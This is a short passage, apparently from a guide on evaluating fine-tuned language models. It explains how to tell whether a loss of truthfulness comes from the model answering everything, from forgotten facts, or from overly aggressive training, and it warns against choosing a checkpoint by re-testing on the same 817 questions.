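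Comparing the measures also helps identify the cause. If the model still recalls its old facts but no longer declines questions, it has probably learned to answer everything, and needs to be trained to answer "I don't know" to questions it can't answer correctly. If it has lost old facts but still declines questions, interference is more likely. If its MMLU score has also fallen sharply, the training was probably too aggressive overall, and the truthfulness scores aren't very informative until that is fixed.

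The developer has to test again after each repair, and reusing the same questions gradually makes the test less reliable. A developer who tries twenty checkpoints on the same 817 questions and keeps the best one has selected partly for luck. The private misconception questions are most useful here, as long as nobody looks at the results on them until the final candidate is ready.
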